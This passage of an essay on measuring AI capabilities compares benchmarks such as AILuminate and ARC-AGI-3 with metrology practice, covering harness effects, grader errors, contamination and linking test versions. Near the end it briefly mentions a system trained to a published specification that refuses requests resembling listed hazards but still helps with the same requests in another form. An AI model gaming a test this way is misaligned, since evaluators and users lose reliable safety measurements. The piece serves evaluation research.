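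Evaluators who search for the best prompt may fit it to the test items. To prevent this, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and reporting only the result on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. For GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, that leaves about 50 for the reported result. The standard error of a score of 78 per cent would then be 5.9 points, twice the error with all 198. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark could keep a bigger share for the final test.

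Evaluators should also record the model's version, its settings and the company that serves it. According to NAAIMES, two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one accepts shorter inputs. For benchmarks that change, NAAIMES recommends version numbers that distinguish a redesign from an addition or a bug fix. But a version number only identifies the test and doesn't convert a score from one version to another. Even a bug fix can change scores a lot, as the corrected answers in FrontierMath did.

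This guidance mainly sets out what evaluators have to decide and report. Because it applies to any automated benchmark, it can't specify the population of tasks or the right budget for a particular capability. NAAIMES also leaves out tests of AI agents. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

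### AILuminate: a standard for harmful answers

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, created AILuminate to measure how often a chatbot's answers violate written guidelines on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialized advice. The guidelines are separate from the prompts, so MLCommons can replace the prompts without changing what counts as a violation.

MLCommons lists 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test. It designed the two halves to be statistically equivalent in their coverage of hazards. It openly released a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request. It keeps the official prompts private so that developers can't train on them, and runs the official test itself.

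This design makes it possible to check for overfitting. If a system gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of the prompts in each half, the two measured rates should differ by only about

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 12,000) ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percentage points, provided the prompts behave like independent samples. A system with a rate of 1.0 per cent on the practice prompts and 1.5 per cent on the official ones has probably adapted to the practice set.

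A group of AI models, fine-tuned for the purpose, grades the answers. When violations are rare, even a few false alarms matter. If v is the true violation rate, m the share of violations that the graders miss and f the share of acceptable answers that they wrongly flag, the measured rate is

v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f

With v = 1 per cent, m = 20 per cent and f = 1 per cent, the measured rate is 1.8 per cent. A second system with half as many violations would have a measured rate of 1.4 per cent, so it would seem only about a fifth safer. These error rates are invented, but the effect is a reason to treat graders as part of the measuring instrument and to publish their error rates.

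The final grade is also relative. MLCommons compares each system's violation rate with the rates of several open reference models, chosen from the best small ones available. A system with 1 per cent violations looks good beside a reference model with 2 per cent but ordinary beside one with 1 per cent. If MLCommons updates the reference models, a system's grade can change even though its answers haven't. Artefact standards have the same weakness. Publishing the violation rate with the grade would avoid this problem.

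AILuminate doesn't specify how often real users ask such questions, so its result isn't the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use. MLCommons also sends the system one prompt at a time, which presumably misses harm that develops over a long conversation.

### Two official scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark maintained by the non-profit foundation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same hidden games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize had run the model through two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test.

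The Standard harness is a minimal interface shared by every company's models. It lets a model write notes and carry them forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, score in per cent | Provider Adapter, score in per cent |
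|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The reasoning-effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but by only 3 on the other, so no fixed correction can convert results from one harness to the other. The small differences in the right-hand column may be noise, since ARC Prize uses a single run. Choosing the best of six noisy runs as the headline figure also tends to overstate the score slightly.

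OpenAI had raised the issue in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the outcome, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its main point.

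Both sides have reasonable arguments. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings customers get in its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied in July that a standardized approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize had also argued that the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a harness for a particular task. The Decoder described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. This result is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker one against a general memory feature, which helps with any long task.

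A definition would have to specify what the model may remember between actions, who manages that memory, how much reasoning the model may do, and whether it may run code. It would also have to specify whether the result describes the model alone or the model together with its software. Once these details are fixed, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are values of two different quantities, like the Research and Motor octane numbers of the same petrol. ARC Prize now treats them this way and labels each result with its harness.

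The labels are easy to lose when people compare scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its earlier coverage made the same comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a gain of 55 percentage points instead of 92.

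ARC Prize's written rules lag behind its practice. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run on the hidden games at $10,000, but the twelve Astra runs in the table cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The NAAIMES institutes have also tested models together. They held a first exercise in November 2024 and a second in February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. The second and third exercises have detailed reports.

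The second exercise examined whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, respond as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated up to 699 English prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, into nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. Each institute then had people judge the answers in the languages it knew, and compared their judgments with an AI judge's.

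The third exercise had two parts. In the first, the institutes tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore again ran the main tests. In the second, the institutes of Britain, the European Union and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and then each varied some of the settings.

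| | Kilogram comparison | Languages | Fraud and leakage | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the institutes share | Weights that BIPM compares | Prompts, models and most runs | Tasks, models and most runs | Tasks, models and baseline settings |
| What each does separately | The whole realization | Translation and human judgment | Translation and human judgment | Runs with varied settings |
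| What the results mainly show | Whether realizations agree | Effects of language; human and AI judges disagree | The same, for agents | Effects of settings |

In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers. A common reason was that the AI judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement of between 15 and 41 per cent for agents, depending on the judge and the language.

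The human judgments were not a fixed reference either. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Some prompts also didn't have the same correct answer everywhere. One prompt treated copying a poem by T. S. Eliot as a breach of copyright, but Canada's institute pointed out that his copyright there had expired in 2016. More careful annotation couldn't have resolved this, because the exercise hadn't specified which country's law applied.

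Software caused further trouble. One hacking puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts. A search for signs of technical faults, such as missing files and timeouts, found them in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, and a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models.)

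These exercises were useful rehearsals, but they left less of the work to each participant than a key comparison does. When one institute runs the models and others judge the answers, any fault in the first institute's set-up affects everyone. The hacking tests come closer, since three institutes ran them. But the statistical model that fitted the results best has terms for the task, the AI model and the settings, and none for the institute, whereas a kilogram comparison is mainly meant to estimate the differences between institutes. Seah and colleagues write that the network wanted to understand methodological problems, and that the test results were not the primary focus.

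A closer equivalent would have each institute build its own test set from the same description of the tasks, with its own harness and graders, and then test the same model. The model would serve as the transfer standard. An open-weight model seems well suited to this because institutes can check that their copies are identical, and a stored copy doesn't change in transit as a mass standard can. The institutes would still need to check how each of them runs the model. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language with slightly different computing environments, which was a small step in this direction. A company's online model is a riskier choice because the company can change how it serves the model between tests.

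### Linking an old version to a new one

Examination boards have to replace their questions every year while keeping scores comparable. They do this by *equating*, or finding the score on one version that corresponds to a given score on another. One common design puts the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions.

Suppose a group of older AI systems was tested on the first version of a benchmark and a group of newer ones on the second. Both groups also answered the same 50 anchor items, which were scored separately. The figures are invented.

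| Group | Average on its version | Standard deviation | Average on the anchor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems, version 1 | 50 | 20 | 48 | 16 |
| Newer systems, version 2 | 60 | 15 | 64 | 12 |

A linear conversion assumes that scores equally many standard deviations from a group's average correspond to each other. Let M be an average and S a standard deviation, with subscript 1 for the older group and 2 for the newer. A score y on version 2 corresponds to an anchor score

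v = M₂(anchor) + [S₂(anchor) / S₂(version 2)] × [y − M₂(version 2)]

and that anchor score corresponds to a version 1 score

x = M₁(version 1) + [S₁(version 1) / S₁(anchor)] × [v − M₁(anchor)]

For a new system that scores 72,

v = 64 + (12/15) × (72 − 60) = 73.6

x = 50 + (20/16) × (73.6 − 48) = 82

So 72 per cent on the second version is equivalent to 82 per cent on the first, which means the second version is harder. The newer group's average of 60 corresponds to 70 on the first version, so the newer systems are 20 points better than the older ones, although the two groups' raw averages differ by only 10.

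Suppose some of the anchor items leaked into the training data of newer systems and raised their anchor average from 64 to 72, without changing the standard deviation. The system that scored 72 now gets an anchor value of 81.6 and a version 1 score of 92, which is 10 points too high. The conversion is the same for every system, so even a newer system that wasn't trained on the leaked items gains 10 points. Adding questions to the second version wouldn't help, because the error is in the link between the versions.

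Evaluators can look for a leak by comparing anchor items with one another. If five of the 50 became much easier relative to the rest, evaluators can drop those five and recalculate. If all 50 leaked, the new version would look hard compared with the anchor items, and evaluators couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it really was harder.

Unlike examination boards, AI evaluators can also store old systems and test them again. Models whose weights were frozen before anyone wrote the second version of a test can't have memorized it. Evaluators can run a group of these models on both versions and use the results to link the two, without repeating any items. The first version must still be free of leaks, and the method works badly if the old models fail nearly everything in the second. The conversion between versions should also be about the same for different groups of models. When it differs,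 as it did for METR's new suite, which lowered old systems' results and raised recent ones', the versions may not measure quite the same thing.

Errors build up with each link between test versions, as they did when WHO replaced the insulin batch. Using the same group of models to link several versions would reduce this.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

Metrologists protect their best standards by using them rarely. ARC Prize does much the same with test items. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

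The public games show people how the test works and let developers check their software, so they are better for practice than for supporting strong claims. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to outside companies to test their models. It requires the companies not to retain the data but accepts that some games may leak over time. Few people ever have access to the fully private games. NIST's programme of tests on hidden data will initially cover models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS.

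BIPM checks its working cylinders against ones it seldom touches. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for a similar reason. It accepts an outside submission only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The last of these limits is wide, but with only 25 public games it may have to be. If scores on individual games had a standard deviation of 40 points, chance alone would give the gap a standard error of

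√(40²/25 + 40²/55) ≈ 9.6 points

A small advantage from practising on the public games would easily escape notice.

It isn't clear which set of games is harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March, describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent in the official results, which fits the paper's description. AILuminate avoids this problem by making its practice and official prompts equivalent. ARC Prize deliberately made its sets different to test whether systems can cope with new kinds of games, so it needs a way to convert scores between them, or at least a settled view of their relative difficulty, before a gap in scores can reveal a leak.

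### A mise en pratique for one capability

A mise en pratique for an AI capability would combine these elements in one document. The table sketches one for repairing software faults. It follows the structure of BIPM's document for the kilogram, but the details are only illustrative.

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The share of faults repaired, among all faults that users reported in 1,000 named open-source projects in 2026, with equal weight for each fault |
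| Scoring rule | A repair succeeds if the program then behaves as the report requires and nothing else breaks |
| Conditions | The project as it stood before the original repair, no internet access, a stated harness and token budget, one attempt |
| First method | Test repairs to a random sample of faults with automatic checks written from the reports, without reference to the original repairs |
| Second method | Have experienced programmers review repairs to a separate random sample, without knowing which system made them |
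| Uncertainty | Sampling, wrong checks, disagreement between reviewers, contamination |
| Distribution | Public faults for practice, hidden ones for published claims, and a reserve that evaluators rarely use |
| Comparison | Several institutes test the same frozen models once a year, each with its own sample and harness |
| Replacement | Test frozen models on the old and new samples and publish the conversion with its uncertainty |

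Automatic checks may reject a correct but unusual repair, and reviewers may overlook a subtle mistake. If both methods give about 70 per cent, neither problem is likely to be large. But both methods use the same list of projects, so their agreement wouldn't show that those projects represent software in general. As with the kilogram, it should be possible to add other methods later.

The 2026 date in the definition creates a problem that kilogram experiments don't have. Programmers will publish repairs for most of that year's faults, and later AI systems may train on them. An institute could move the date forward each year to use new faults, but then it would measure a slightly different population each time. Or it could keep the 2026 population and hide a sample, although the original repairs would remain public.

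### Arguments for writing one

The most direct benefit would be comparable claims. UK AISI expects agreed practices among leading institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. A shared definition would go further, because companies would have to report the same quantity or give theirs another name. The confusion over Astra shows the need for a shared definition, though clear labels alone would have prevented most of it.

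A separate definition would also make it easier to replace tests. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, with fresh tasks, because the old ones leak. Each new version also tests additional abilities, so the scores don't form one continuous series. That suits researchers who want to find what AI can't yet do, but it is less useful to governments and companies that want to know how much better this year's systems are at the same job. A mise en pratique would mainly serve those governments and companies.

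Errors such as the unfair tests in SWE-bench would also be easier to diagnose. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks where technical faults repeatedly cause failures. Whether a missing file counts as such a fault depends on whether the measurand assumes a working computer. This part of the argument is an inference from their results, since they don't propose a mise en pratique.

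### Arguments against

Critics could say that it is too early for an official document. NIST describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and NAAIMES has yet to publish guidance on agents. ARC Prize allowed only its standard interface on the official leaderboard in March 2026 and added a second harness by September. An official document written in March might have delayed that change, or committed evaluators to conditions that many soon found incomplete. The first draft for the kilogram took almost nine years to come into force, but the kilogram stayed the same during that time. Voluntary guidance that institutes can revise every few months reduces this danger, but frequent revisions make results harder to compare.

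Cost is a more practical objection. The twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total, for one model with one run per setting. If five institutes each ran Astra three times at maximum effort on the Standard harness, they would spend about $390,000 at the same prices, excluding the cost of writing and checking tasks. NAAIMES recognizes that outside evaluators often lack resources, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute recommends first identifying the decision an evaluation will inform and starting with light tests. By that standard, a full mise en pratique makes sense only where many people will rely on the same claim for years. A cheaper comparison could use small open models, since its purpose is to test the evaluators.

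Publishing a specification also shows developers what to train for. MLCommons keeps its official prompts private for this reason, and Canada's institute, according to UK AISI, argues for broad transparency while withholding details that could contaminate a test. Both approaches let evaluators publish the definition and hide the items. This works fairly well when the specification covers thousands of varied tasks, because a system that learns to do all of them has acquired the capability. With a narrow specification, developers could generate millions of similar tasks and raise the score without seeing a hidden item. The danger is greatest for tests of harmful behaviour, where a system might learn to refuse requests that look like the published hazards but still help with the same requests in another form.

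The hardest objection is that tests become obsolete so quickly. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder, and by September Astra had reached 99.9 per cent with one of the harnesses. A committee could hardly have organized one round of comparisons in that time. A definition remains valid even when every system scores well, and differences near the top can still matter. A system that fails 2 per cent of the time makes twenty times as many mistakes as one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, which is a large difference to a buyer with a million tasks. But measuring such small failure rates takes thousands of reliable items, and if 1 per cent of them were faulty, the results would mostly reflect errors in the test. Researchers at the frontier have little reason to pay for that work. ARC Prize is already considering how to test open-ended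 innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, though nobody has yet written a satisfactory definition of either.
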